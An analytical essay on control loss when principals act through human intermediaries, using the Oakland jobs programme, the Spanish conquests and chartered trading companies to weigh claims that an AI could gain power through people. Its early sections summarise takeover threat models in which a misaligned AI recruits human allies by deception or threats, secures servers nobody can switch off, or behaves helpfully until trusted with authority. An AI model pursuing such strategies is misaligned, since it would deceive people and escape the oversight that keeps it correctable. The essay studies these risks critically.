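# Acting through human intermediaries, and what it means for AI systems that direct organisations

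## Acting through other people, and the claim that an AI could

Acting through intermediaries means getting something done by directing other people to do it. Rulers, generals and company boards have always worked this way, since one person can be in only one place at a time. An AI system is even more limited, because it runs on servers and produces only text, images and computer commands. When no robot is available, it needs a person to do physical work. Perrigo (2026), in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*, reported that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had the job of managing human employees at a San Francisco store. On RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents hire people, tasks include inspecting a storefront and collecting a package.

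Economists, historians and scholars of public administration have long asked how much of what someone intends gets carried out when they act through other people. Whether an AI system could get its way through people is a newer question, and some researchers think the safety of advanced AI depends partly on the answer.

### Terms

A *principal* is whoever wants something done and directs others to do it: a person, a body such as a ministry, or an AI system. An *intermediary* is a person who acts on a principal's behalf. An *AI agent* is software built on an AI model that takes actions by itself. (Economists also say "agent" for the human intermediary, so the "principal-agent problem" below has nothing to do with software as such.)

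Suppose a shop owner lives in another city and wants the shop open by eight. She tells the manager, who tells a clerk. The manager and clerk form a *chain*, a series of intermediaries who each pass on or carry out what the one before asked. The owner has *formal authority*, a recognised right to give orders, which comes from law, office or, as here, contract. The clerk has *discretion*, which is room to decide what an instruction means (for example, whether "open" means just unlocked, or also lit, staffed and with change in the till) and whether and how to carry it out. *Control loss* is the part of the owner's intention that goes undone because it passed through other people, and a longer chain gives it more places to happen.

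Chains fail in three ways. *Resistance* is refusal, delay or half-hearted work by an intermediary who understands the instruction, such as a clerk who knows to open the shop at eight but arrives at nine. *Distortion* is a change to an instruction as it passes down the chain, or to a report as it passes up. The manager might tell the clerk to open "in the morning" instead of at eight, or tell the owner that the shop opened on time when it did not. A *leak* is disclosure of the principal's activity to people outside the chain, and it can ruin the principal even when everyone has done as asked.

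Intermediaries also differ in why they act. A hired person works for pay. An ordered person obeys because the principal has formal authority or can punish them. A persuaded person believes the task is worth doing. An unaware person does not know whom they serve, like a courier delivering a parcel for a customer they never meet. One person can fit several of these descriptions (a soldier draws pay, takes orders and may believe in the war), but the mix affects which failures to expect. Persuaded people may work hard and then stop once their own aim is met. Unaware people cannot reveal whom they serve or correct a badly worded instruction by considering its purpose, but they have no reason to keep quiet about what they see.

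### The principal-agent problem

The *principal-agent problem* is the difficulty of getting someone to act in your interest when their interests differ from yours and you cannot fully see what they do.

An employer offers a worker $100 to count the stock in a warehouse. Counting properly is tedious enough that the worker would want $30 to do it. The employer sees only the finished list. A spot check exposes a made-up list one time in five, and a worker who fails the check gets nothing. An honest count is therefore worth $100 − $30 = $70 to the worker. A made-up list has a four in five chance of earning $100, which is worth $80 on average, so a worker who weighs only the pay and the tedium will make up the list.

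If *w* is the wage, *e* the cost of the effort and *p* the chance of being caught, honest work pays at least as well as cheating when *w* − *e* ≥ (1 − *p*)*w*, which simplifies to *p* × *w* ≥ *e*. When the effort costs $30, the employer can meet this condition by checking often enough to raise the chance of detection to 30% at a wage of $100, or by raising the wage to $150 at a 20% chance of detection. But if an accurate count is worth only $140 to the employer, no wage worth paying will secure an honest count at a 20% chance of detection. The employer loses a count worth far more than the $30 of effort it takes, only because they cannot fully observe the work.

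Real workers have pride, habits and a next job to think of, so plenty of them would count honestly for $100. Employers rely on all three. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2022) describes hiring a contractor called Bob, who wants money for himself. The arrangement works because Bob gets paid, has no access to the company bank account, and would face social and legal trouble if he stole. Carlsmith asks whether people could manage an AI system the same way, and warns that the method weakens as Bob gets better at hacking or avoiding detection.

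The difficulty is different when the employer is an AI system. Software that reads every message and receipt might raise *p* well above what a human manager achieves. But deterrence also requires a penalty, such as withholding pay, dismissal or a lawsuit, and an AI system without formal authority needs a person or company with that authority to impose one.

### The argument that a body is not necessary

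A *misaligned* AI is one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. A common reason not to worry about such a system is that it would be stuck inside a computer. The usual reply is that it could get people to take physical actions for it, since people regularly do things for strangers they know only online.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of this claim in his book *Superintelligence*. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8* summarises his list of six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. Two of them bear directly on intermediaries: social manipulation, which wins support, and economic productivity, which earns money to spend on the takeover. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation.

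Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy who now works at Anthropic, drops that requirement. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he assumes AI systems roughly as capable as people and bases his argument on how many there could be. On his assumptions, training the first such system takes about 10^30 computing operations, and running one copy takes about 10^14 operations a second. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, so the computers that trained the system could run several hundred million copies for a year. Those copies would still need somewhere to run that nobody could switch off. Karnofsky expects that AIs could recruit human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment later, and that these allies would rent servers and hold property in their own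 names. The humans would contribute a legal identity more than physical force, and a fairly small number of them might be enough.

Carlsmith is more guarded. He lists human labour as one of eleven factors that could decide whether an AI's bid for power succeeds, and says an AI might obtain it through payment, promises, persuasion or coercion. How much human labour matters depends on how much physical work machines already do. He also stresses that seeking power is different from getting it.

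The claim that an AI system can get people to do physical tasks needs little defence now that a shop and a marketplace already run that way. The more ambitious part of the argument, that an AI system could go from directing errands to having power over people who would object, is in dispute.

### The sceptical reply

Sceptics can answer that an AI working through people has the same weaknesses as a human organisation. However fast the software plans, people still carry out the work at human speed. Those people also have their own interests, as in the warehouse, and they talk to spouses, colleagues, reporters and the police.

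Some of the material for this reply comes from Carlsmith, who notes that an AI that outperforms the best individual workers may not outperform the best human collectives using the best available technology. Concealment is also hard where governments, banks and employers already monitor activity, and scientific development and manufacturing can need large, noticeable infrastructure. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom *Superintelligence 8* quotes, doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. He points out that brain size grew more before humans than in the final step to humans, yet the earlier growth brought no comparable power. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a response to Karnofsky on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects more mildly that his scenario leaves out geopolitics and the general messiness of events.

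The essay *Liberty by Design* describes the same human restraints. Institutions often avoid illegal acts because employees might refuse or alert the public, and most soldiers would not fire on civilians even under a direct order. The essay warns that these restraints disappear once an institution no longer needs its people. If that is right, the sceptical reply holds as long as the principal depends on human labour, but weakens with every job a machine takes over.

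An AI might also be able to avoid much of the problem. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (July 2025), Karnofsky guessed that the main obstacle for AIs attempting a takeover might be coordinating with one another. He also suggested that an AI's best strategy might be to do nothing wrong and simply be helpful until people had put it in charge of more and more. Employees would then follow the AI's instructions because their employer had told them to. The AI's formal authority would be real, and nobody would have a secret to leak. The sceptic's point about talkative humans therefore has little force here, and the remaining question is what the employees would do when the instructions changed.

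### Three conquests as precedents

Some writers have turned to history to judge how far a weak outsider can get by acting through other people. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) covers three conquests that began within about thirty years of each other. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. By his final assault on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and, by Kokotajlo's figures, between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, seized the emperor, gave orders through him, and later ruled through puppets. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with a thousand or so Portuguese soldiers, had taken strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, also with crucial help from local allies.

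Kokotajlo thinks better weapons explain part of this, but he doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment and training would have taken over Mexico. He guesses that the missing factor was strategic and diplomatic skill, which the invaders had learned in earlier conquests. They knew how to win allies and when they could get away with breaking their word. He concludes that the contest to imagine with AI is "humans vs. humans-with-AI-advisers", in which the winning side's advisers end up as the real rulers. An AI would then need only a modest edge over its opponents.

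Kokotajlo says that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. He answers the charge of cherry-picking by arguing that three such successes from one small region in one short period can hardly be a coincidence. He had not heard of Afonso until the morning he began writing, when he looked for a third case because the first two led him to expect one. This is a fair argument against chance, but it does not show that he has the cause right, and specialists give a rather different account of events in Mexico.

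### Whose war was it?

In the opening chapter of Matthew and Oudijk's *Indian Conquistadors* (2007), a collection on the Spaniards' indigenous allies, the historians Michel Oudijk and Matthew Restall estimate that some 500 Spaniards fought at the siege of Tenochtitlan alongside at least 24,000 allies. The totals are uncertain, partly because the records often count captains, each of whom led a squadron of 200 or 400 men. But under any plausible correction the allies far outnumbered the Spaniards, and the two historians describe the Spaniards' "utter dependence" on native warriors. The allies also provided guides, spies and interpreters, so Cortés learned much of what he knew about the country from people with a stake in what he did next.

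Restall's later book, *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, goes further. According to Cañizares-Esguerra's (2019) review, the people of Tlaxcala, a city-state hostile to the Aztecs, chose the Spaniards' route to the capital, including a detour to the city of Cholula, where a massacre of the local lords followed. Cortés wrote to the Spanish king that he had acted to prevent treachery. Restall argues that the Tlaxcalans planned the killing to punish Cholula for leaving their alliance and joining the Aztecs. On this reading, Cortés was closer to being the Tlaxcalans' intermediary than their principal, and his letter gave his own superior a distorted account. The final siege was likewise a war among factions of the Nahua, the Nahuatl-speaking peoples of central Mexico, in which Spaniards took part.

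*Memories of Conquest* (Matthew, 2012) describes something similar in Guatemala. Thousands of central Mexican and Oaxacan warriors invaded alongside a few hundred Spaniards between 1524 and 1528, and the warriors' descendants remembered a joint campaign. Once we take the allies' numbers and leadership seriously, Matthew writes, "it becomes difficult to think of this as Spanish expansion at all".

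Both sides had reasons to exaggerate their own part. Spaniards reported to the king in the hope of offices and pensions, and indigenous towns petitioned him for privileges in return for their service. *Native conquistadors* (2021), by the archaeologist David Carballo for Oxford University Press, compares two painted histories of the first encounter in Tlaxcala. One, which the Tlaxcalans commissioned when they wanted to look steadfastly loyal to Spain, shows locals bringing turkeys and other food. The other, by their Otomi neighbours, includes horsemen beheading people. The Spaniards' need for allies to win is no longer in dispute, but nobody is likely to establish from such self-interested accounts exactly who commanded whom on a given day.

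This evidence most weakens Kokotajlo's claim about cunning, since people who already wanted Tenochtitlan to fall did not need much persuading or directing. His claim that a small outside force can end up in control by joining a local quarrel holds up better. Oudijk and Restall themselves describe the Spaniards as the war's initiators and ultimate beneficiaries. Carballo suggests that the allies accepted the bargain because they expected Spain to rule as Mesoamerican empires did, taxing subjects and mostly leaving local politics alone, whereas Spain was building an empire of direct rule. Tlaxcala did secure partial autonomy for the rest of the century. In principal-agent terms, the two sides' interests coincided until victory and diverged afterwards.

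The other objection is disease. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520, before the final siege, and an epidemic had also struck the Inca empire before Pizarro arrived. If disease was the main cause of the conquests, they show little about what a small force can do through allies. After readers pressed this point, Kokotajlo added the qualification that such conquests happen "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", then withdrew it after reading three history books. His best evidence is Afonso, who succeeded without the help of an epidemic, although he took ports and never tried to rule whole empires. For Mexico and Peru, the disagreement is about what an epidemic does to a state. Even if disease had killed nine people in ten, the survivors would have vastly outnumbered the Spaniards, but a society that loses so many people may also lose its chain of command, which would weaken it by much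 more than nine-tenths. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Restall attributes the conquests to a combination of epidemic disease, native disunity and metal weapons. That seems the safest reading, and it makes Mexico and Peru weak evidence for what an outsider could do in a healthy, functioning society.

### The choice of cases

The records of the conquests contain little about what each intermediary understood and chose to do, which is where the principal-agent problem is most interesting. Seven of the ten cases that follow are better documented. They come from the study of human organisations, and in each of them a principal depended on other people and left enough evidence for investigators, courts or scholars to compare the intention with the result. They cover paid work, command and shared belief, in both open and secret organisations. They are not a random sample, so counting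 successes and failures across them would mean little. The records also overrepresent scandals and exposed conspiracies, because orders carried out quietly leave less paper and conspiracies that nobody exposed leave none.

In the other three cases, AI systems direct people. These cases are direct evidence, but they are few and recent. Past human principals are evidence only by analogy. None of them could run many copies of themselves at once or read every message in the organisation, and all of them had a standing among other people that an AI system may lack.

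## The Oakland jobs programme and the mathematics of long chains

In 1966 the US Economic Development Administration (EDA) announced that its spending in Oakland, California, would create about 3,000 jobs. It wanted the jobs to go to the long-term unemployed, most of whom belonged to racial minorities. Congress had already authorised the money, and EDA had about $23 million for the city. Six years later the agency had spent roughly $10 million. Fewer than 100 new jobs existed, and few if any had gone to the people it set out to help. These figures come from *Implementation* (Pressman and Wildavsky, 1984), first published in 1973.

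### What EDA needed from other people

EDA planned to create jobs in Oakland through other organisations rather than hire people itself. It would pay the Port of Oakland, a local public agency, to build an aircraft maintenance hangar. The Port would lease the hangar to the airline World Airways, which would hire unemployed people, first for the construction work and later for skilled maintenance. Miernyk (1977) points out in *EDA and the Objectives of Regional Development Policy* that few of the unemployed had the skills for such work. The plan therefore also needed a training scheme, which brought in the Department of Labor.

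EDA was the principal, and the Port and World Airways were its intermediaries, but EDA's only formal authority over the airline came from a contract whose terms the airline could negotiate. World Airways objected to any clause that would let EDA take money back if hiring fell short, and agreed only to put a hiring plan in the contract. In 1968 the Port estimated that the hangar would cost nearly $5 million more than planned and asked EDA to cover the difference. EDA tried to use the request to get firmer hiring commitments from the airline, then turned the Port down in early 1969. Construction stood still in the meantime. The airline then withdrew its hiring plan and offered one that promised less minority employment. EDA's main way to press the airline was to withhold money, but that also delayed the hangar where the jobs would be.

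The training scheme went no better. It needed approval from World Airways, from offices in the Department of Labor and the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, from California's employment department and from EDA itself. Reviews and negotiations took nearly two years, and in 1968 the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare vetoed the plan. The Port did not hire architects for the hangar until mid-1971, five years after the announcement.

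None of these bodies opposed jobs for the unemployed. O'Toole notes in *The EDA in Oakland* (2011) that money was available, local actors seemed well disposed and conflict looked minimal. He quotes Pressman and Wildavsky's diagnosis that the causes of failure "were of a prosaic and everyday character". Everyone involved had other concerns. The airline wanted to limit its financial risk, and the Port wanted someone else to pay for the overrun. According to Miernyk, even EDA's Washington staff did not share the urgency of the young task force the agency had assigned to Oakland.

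The programme did meet resistance, including a veto and hard bargaining by the airline. But neither the airline nor whoever issued the veto had to dislike the programme's purpose to stall it. A participant who supports the goal but holds out for slightly better terms can cause as much delay as an opponent.

### How complete was the failure?

The mayor of Oakland, John Reading, rejected the whole account. In December 1973, after the *New York Times* reviewed the book favourably, he wrote a letter to the editor saying that the Port had reported more than 5,000 jobs, about 40% of them held by minorities, as a result of a new terminal and an industrial park. Miernyk, who obtained a copy of the letter from EDA staff, adds that the agency had spent more than $26 million on 53 projects in Oakland by the end of 1972.

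The mayor and the Port had good reason to report high job numbers, and some of those jobs might have come to Oakland anyway. Miernyk could not settle the matter, because the regular employment figures covered five counties. Unemployment across those counties rose from 5.0% to 5.7% between 1965 and 1972, but that is weak evidence about Oakland alone. The dispute over the total doesn't affect the history of the hangar and the training scheme, but it does make the claim that the entire programme achieved almost nothing less certain.

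Some of the shortfall probably came from EDA's economics, which Pressman and Wildavsky also blamed, rather than from control loss. The agency subsidised employers' buildings and equipment on a promise of later hiring, when it could have subsidised wages once employers had hired the intended workers. Perfectly obedient intermediaries might therefore have built the hangar and still employed few of the long-term unemployed.

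### Seventy agreements

To explain why a programme with so little opposition stalled, Pressman and Wildavsky counted the 70 separate agreements it required. Suppose that each participant is asked once and agrees with probability *p*, independently of the others, and that a single refusal stops everything. The chance of getting all 70 agreements is then *p*^70.

| Chance of each agreement | Chance of all 70 | Number of agreements that brings the chance below one half |
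|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.49 | 69 |
| 95% | 0.03 | 14 |
| 90% | 0.0006 | 7 |

An official who approves nine requests in ten could fairly claim to be cooperative. But if the programme needs approval from seventy such officials in a row, it has about one chance in 1,600 of getting all of them. For the programme to have even odds, each official would have to be about 99% likely to agree.

Many federal programmes succeed, although this calculation implies that hardly any should, so something in it must be wrong or at least unusual. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, tested the model and concluded that its "proof" depends on its assumptions, that the probabilities have no empirical basis, and that it fits only one special case of how programmes are carried out. Nobody had measured whether the Port of Oakland, for example, was 95% or 99% likely to agree at each step. O'Toole likewise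 remarks that Pressman and Wildavsky told a gripping story and fitted the theory to it afterwards.

These objections mean that the table cannot be treated as a forecast. Its arithmetic still shows how fast small doubts compound when every consent is required. It also explains why the people involved may not anticipate the trouble, since each of them sees one agreement, which looks likely.

### Asking again

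In *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox* (1982), Elinor Bowen changes the assumptions and argues that a fuller use of probability theory makes success look much more likely. Bowen also draws practical advice from the theory. Organisers can persist after a refusal, package several approvals together, use early approvals to encourage later ones, or cut the policy down so that it needs less agreement.

Asking again after a refusal greatly improves the odds in the bottom row of the table. If each participant has a 10% chance of refusing, and a second request has the same odds as the first, the chance of two refusals in a row is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Each agreement is then 99% likely, and the chance of getting all 70 rises from 0.0006 to 0.49. Allowing a third request makes each agreement 99.9% likely and raises the chance of getting all 70 to about 0.93.

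Packaging works by reducing the number of approvals needed. If the organisers could combine the 70 agreements into ten packages, each with a 90% chance of approval, the chance of getting all ten approved would be 0.35 on a single try and 0.90 if each package could be retried once. That assumes people will approve a package as readily as a single item. They may not, since they can reject a whole package over one objectionable item, although a participant who loses on one item might accept the package for the sake of another.

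In a bandwagon, each agreement makes the next more likely, so the answers are not independent. Suppose the first participant has a 10% chance of refusing, and each agreement cuts the next participant's chance of refusing by a tenth, to 9%, then 8.1%, and so on. The chance that all 70 agree is then about 0.36 without any retries. Momentum can also run the other way, since one conspicuous refusal may make the remaining participants wonder what they have missed.

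Miernyk favours simplification. He proposes letting companies deduct the whole cost of a new plant in a depressed area from their tax bill, and paying them a temporary wage subsidy for unemployed people they hire, which would leave the government with relatively few decisions to make. But he also describes a British scheme that proved expensive because it was so unselective. From September 1967, Britain subsidised the wages of all manufacturing employers in its development areas, at about 7% of the wage bill. Some of the approvals that slow a programme down are meant to stop money going to the wrong people, and simplifying the programme removes those too.

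The optimistic numbers for persistence depend on the assumption that an official who refuses might agree on another day. This is reasonable when the trouble is a missing form or an overworked office, but it poorly describes an airline that does not want to risk having to repay the government. Suppose half of the refusals in the 90% row are firm, so that 5% of participants will never agree. Unlimited retries can then raise the chance of each agreement only to 95%, and the chance of all 70 only to about 3%. If every refusal is firm, retrying raises neither chance.

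Retrying also takes time, which the table leaves out. Even if nobody refuses, seventy agreements obtained one after another at one month each take nearly six years. Organisers can seek some of them at the same time, but others depend on earlier agreements. For example, an architect cannot finish the plans for a hangar until its owner and funder agree on the budget.

### Loss from one level to the next

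The Oakland participants were mostly separate bodies, and several of them could stop the programme outright. Inside a single organisation, a superior can give orders, and a subordinate who disagrees usually bends the order a little instead of vetoing it. Two economists, Gordon Tullock in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965) and Anthony Downs in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), described how this makes authority leak away in a tall hierarchy, meaning that superiors lose control over what their subordinates do.

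A person at the top has no time for detail, so she gives a general order. Her deputy turns it into more specific ones, and in deciding what she must have meant, he leans a little towards what he wants himself. The people below him do the same with his orders. Nobody has disobeyed, but by the time the order reaches the bottom, a fair part of the work serves purposes she never had. Downs concluded that the control of those at the top weakens as an organisation grows.

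Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, turned this idea into a model of how big a company should get. A share *a* of the principal's intention survives each step down the hierarchy, so *a*^*k* survives *k* steps. If *a* is 0.9, five steps leave 0.59. The Oakland calculation uses the same multiplication, but there a failure at any link stops everything, whereas in Williamson's model each link loses part of the intention and passes on the rest.

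An organisation's size is limited because each manager can supervise only a certain number of people, *s*. An organisation with *k* steps has *s*^*k* workers at the bottom, so an owner who wants many more workers has to add a level of managers. Each new level multiplies the wage bill by roughly *s* but useful output by only *a* × *s*, so costs eventually exceed output.

A worked example shows how abruptly this can happen. Suppose each manager supervises five people and *a* is 0.9. A worker whose whole effort served the owner's purpose would bring in $100,000 a year after other costs, and everyone, including the person at the top, earns $50,000. (In Williamson's model pay rises with rank, which makes tall organisations more expensive still.)

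| Steps below the top | Share of intention that survives | Workers at the bottom | Total staff | Yearly surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 5 | 6 | $150,000 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 25 | 31 | $475,000 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 125 | 156 | $1.3 million |
| 4 | 0.66 | 625 | 781 | $2.0 million |
| 5 | 0.59 | 3,125 | 3,906 | −$10.8 million |

The organisation is most profitable at 781 people. Adding a fifth step to the chain would lose money, because each worker would bring in about $59,000 but cost about $62,500, including a share of the managers' wages.

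The result is extremely sensitive to *a*, however. If 95% of the intention survives each step instead of 90%, with everything else unchanged, the best organisation has eight steps and about 488,000 people. The model therefore explains clearly why control loss could limit size, but it can't be used to estimate the limit unless someone can measure *a* quite precisely. It is hard to see how anyone would do that, since a principal's intention is seldom exact enough to measure what percentage of it survives.

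Later economists looked more closely at where the loss comes from. In *Organizational Diseconomies of Scale* (1990), McAfee and McMillan start with a manager who knows more than the owner about what the firm can do, and can profit from that knowledge. The owner can recover part of the gain only by accepting some inefficiency, which depends on the length of the hierarchy. This again limits the firm's size, even if nobody misunderstands an order. Williamson had held the quality of communication between levels fixed, but in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (2015), Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn let it change over time. They use a simulation to argue that hierarchies eventually lose control for good, though they present this as a conjecture.

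### Whether people know when someone is watching

Williamson treated the surviving share as a given. In *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm* (1978), Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz asked how supervisors get people to work, and found that whether there is a limit to a firm's size depends on the answer. They compared employees who can tell when someone is monitoring them with employees who cannot.

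The introduction's example of a warehouse worker whose employer makes spot checks helps explain the difference. If the worker knows the check always comes on a Friday, he will count the stock honestly on Fridays. If everyone in the hierarchy above him behaves the same way, a supervisor whose own boss watches her half the time will supervise half the time, so her workers face even less supervision than she does. The slack multiplies from level to level, much as in Williamson's model.

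If the worker cannot predict the check, the introduction's calculation applies every day, and a high enough wage and chance of a check keep him honest. The same is true of his supervisor and her own boss, so she does carry out the checks, and adding levels does not multiply slack. The owner still has to pay the supervisors. But if each of them oversees five people, the firm needs one supervisor for every five workers, another for every 25, another for every 125 and so on, which adds up to less than one supervisor for every four workers, however many levels there are.

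Calvo and Wellisz therefore find that the height of a firm's hierarchy can limit its size only if employees can tell when they are being monitored. Their analysis also gives a reason to pay higher ranks more even if everyone is equally able. A plausible explanation is that a supervisor who slacks off lets everyone beneath her slack off too, so her effort is worth more to the owner than theirs.

This result is about effort, and it does not cover everything that Tullock and Downs were concerned with. Random checks can stop a worker from inventing a stock list, but they do much less when he counts the wrong warehouse because the instruction changed on its way to him. They also depend on the checker knowing what the owner wanted and on somebody being able to impose a penalty, and EDA could not dismiss World Airways.

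### With an AI in EDA's place

An AI principal would change several of the numbers in these formulas. It could keep asking after a refusal with almost no effort, as Bowen recommends. It could also supervise far more people directly. In the worked example, managers who each oversaw 25 people would put the same 625 workers two steps from the top instead of four, and 81% of the intention would reach them instead of 66%. The surplus would rise from $2 million to about $18 million. A human manager with 25 subordinates would probably give each of them less attention, so *a* would fall, but an AI system that can run many copies of itself would have less of this problem. If it also read every record as it came in, employees would have no unmonitored days to exploit.

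Running attempts in parallel also helps when one success is enough. If each agreement has a 95% chance, one city's programme has about one chance in 36 of getting all 70. A principal that tried the same thing in 100 cities, with independent results, would have a 94% chance of succeeding in at least one. It would also have made up to 7,000 requests, and anyone who received one might mention it to someone else.

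The plan and the law determine how many people must consent, and a principal can't reduce that number by working faster or running more copies of itself. Even with no managers in between, 625 workers still have to do the work. Running a hundred programmes does not help with an approval that only one office can give. An AI system running the Oakland programme could have resubmitted the training scheme every morning for two years, but it would still have needed approval from the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare.

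## Trading companies run by letter from London

The English trading companies of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries employed the people they depended on and could dismiss them, whereas EDA could not dismiss the Port of Oakland or World Airways when they held up its programme. But the companies had great difficulty finding out what their employees were doing. The East India Company, which received a royal monopoly on English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope in 1600, had ships and warehouses six to eight months from London. The Hudson's Bay Company, founded in 1670 to buy furs in what is now Canada, sent its ships into a bay that ice closes for much of the year, so its managers there usually heard from London only once a year.

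If a director in London suspected theft at a warehouse in Madras, he would wait at least a year for a reply to his letter, and the thief might be the one who wrote it. *Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade* (Erikson and Bearman, 2006) points out that the East India Company's resident merchants prepared the market reports and its ships' officers carried them home. The directors therefore learned about Asia mostly from the people they wanted to check on.

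The main temptation for employees was *private trade*, buying and selling for themselves, often with the company's ships, money or privileges. Resident merchants "borrowed" company funds for their own ventures and claimed tax exemptions meant for the company. Ships' officers filled more of the hold with their own goods than the rules allowed. This was an ordinary principal-agent problem, made worse because years could pass between an offence and its punishment.

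### How the Hudson's Bay Company managed its managers

Historians have argued that long delays in correspondence left trading companies unable to control their managers overseas. Carlos and Nicholas (1990), in *Agency Problems in Early Chartered Companies*, argue instead that the Hudson's Bay Company understood the problem and dealt with it through employment contracts, control systems and the social life of its trading posts.

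The contracts gave managers good reason to keep their jobs. The manager of the post at New Severn earned £50 a year in 1690, and the company sent its managers claret, hock and sherry. A University of Oxford case study describes generous yearly rewards for the chief factors, as the managers were called, partly to discourage them from trading on the side.

The control systems included inspections and detailed records. The company set official rates for exchanging its goods for furs. Traders often charged more than the official rate, and the accounts recorded the difference as "overplus", so a director who had never seen a post could get some idea of how hard its manager had bargained. The company also standardised its account books, which made posts easier to compare. When it set up Moose Factory in 1730–31, it sent the new commander a book from Fort Albany to copy.

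The social rules are harder to separate from everyday life at the posts. According to *Covenant Servants*, a history of service on the bay between 1670 and 1782, employees' contracts rested on the older institution of the household, with a master at its head. The company also recruited heavily in Orkney, a group of islands off northern Scotland. Carlos and Nicholas suggest that this may have eased the tensions of living for years in a crowded post. Recruiting there also had practical advantages during the wars with France, when the navy was forcing so many men in London into service that recruits were scarce, and the northern route was safer for ships.

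In a second study, *Managing the Manager* (1993), Carlos and Nicholas tested how well all this worked. They built a model of the company's principal-agent problem, calibrated it by choosing numbers that fit the historical records, and used it to simulate the company's experience. Their estimates indicate that managers could have done serious damage by serving their own interests, but that the company had them under control.

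Such a test can miss successful cheating, because a fur that a manager sold secretly never entered the company's accounts. The conclusion is still believable for this company, because furs are bulky and most had to leave the bay on a few company ships, where somebody could look for them. Carlos and Nicholas do not extend it to every chartered company. They describe the Royal African Company, founded two years later, as having a serious problem, because it had difficulty monitoring its employees, who could easily trade for themselves.

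### What the labourers did

Lower-ranking workers were less orderly. *Work, Discipline, and Conflict in the Hudson's Bay Company, 1770-1870* (Burley, 1993) uses the company's archives to study its labourers and tradesmen as well as its officers. The journals, logs and reports of unusual events that officers and captains had to send to London contain many accounts of men bargaining over their terms, trading privately, defying orders, trying to set their own pace and banding together for higher wages. Most of the men did enough work to keep the company in business, but Burley warns that "acceptance should not be mistaken for blind obedience".

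For the company's first century, Indigenous trappers brought furs to the posts, costs were low, and the men's disobedience, apart from private trade, did little harm to profits. Then traders based in Montreal began buying furs inland, before the furs could reach the bay, and the company had to send its own men inland to compete. It now needed more workers and more effort from each. The men objected to the new strategy, asked for more money and sometimes refused to go. The directors offered them bounties to go.

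In 1810 the directors made more drastic changes. They abolished the bounties, raised the prices employees paid for supplies, introduced piece work and began replacing Orkneymen with recruits from elsewhere. The recruits were unruly, and existing employees resented the changes. A group of Norwegians hired on a form of piece work showed, in Burley's words, "an impressive indifference to the terms of their agreements". After merging with its main rival in 1821, the company returned to its old way of hiring.

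Burley's evidence does not refute Carlos and Nicholas, who were asking about managers, but it suggests that the company looked well controlled for as long as it asked little of its workforce. There may also have been more private trade than the accounts would show. *Covenant Servants* describes employees who trapped or traded for themselves and split the proceeds, sometimes with the company and sometimes with the captain of the supply ship. Sharing with the company brought the private trade into the open. Sharing with the captain helped employees evade inspection, since he was well placed to hide furs from anyone searching his ship.

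### Paying people with permission to trade

The East India Company relied much more on openly allowing its employees to trade for themselves while they traded for the company. In *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company*, Hejeebu (2005) found that employees' contracts worked because of this private trade, which they carried on with the help of company resources, and the threat of dismissal. Salaries did little, and so did the bonds that employees gave before they sailed, which were promises to pay a sum of money if they misbehaved.

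An invented example shows why private trade and dismissal might work so well together. Suppose a merchant has ten years left in Asia and earns £20 a year more than he could at home. He sees a chance to defraud the company of £100, which he would keep even if dismissed. The directors have a one in five chance of finding out, and a dismissal would take two years to reach him. If caught, he would lose eight years at £20, or £160. His expected loss is therefore £32, much less than £100, so the fraud pays. A £100 bond would add only £20 to his expected loss.

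If the company also lets him trade for himself and this brings in £200 a year, dismissal would cost him eight years at £220, or £1,760. A one in five chance of losing that is worth £352, which is more than he would gain from the fraud. In general, honesty pays when *p* × *v* × (*T* − *d*) ≥ *g*, where *p* is the chance of being caught, *v* is how much more the job is worth each year than the next best one, *T* is the years remaining, *d* is the delay before dismissal and *g* is the gain from the fraud. Private trade deters fraud by raising *v*, and it costs the company almost nothing in wages.

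The Hudson's Bay Company used the same logic when it paid its managers well, but its aim was to keep them out of private trade. The drawback of the East India Company's version was that a merchant buying cloth for both the company and himself might keep the best for himself. The threat of dismissal limited how far he went, but he still divided his effort between the company's trade and his own.

### Captains who missed the season

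The company's ship captains went further than it had allowed. Until the late 1670s the company itself took part in the "country trade", carrying goods between Asian ports to help pay for cargoes bound for England. By 1680 it had left this trade to individuals. It also let ships' officers carry their own goods between Asian ports. A captain who had finished the company's business therefore had a good reason to make a few more stops before going home.

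The directors expected a ship to spend about six months in Asia, and their letters demand "quick despatch" and complain of captains who missed the season for rounding the Cape. The company leased its ships and owed the owners a fee for every late return. Erikson and Bearman report that these fees probably came to as much as 36% of a season's profits. The company required an oath, but this did not help. Edward Barlow, a first mate who later became a captain and private trader, wrote of how people had kept it, "let their own consciences be the judge".

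The threat of dismissal worked on the merchants Hejeebu studied but was weak against captains, because the company had limited power over who commanded the ships it hired. The shipowners had the right to sell the command of a vessel, and the buyer could resell it or leave it to an heir. The company could offer captains bonuses for punctuality, but it did not fully reform this system until the 1780s.

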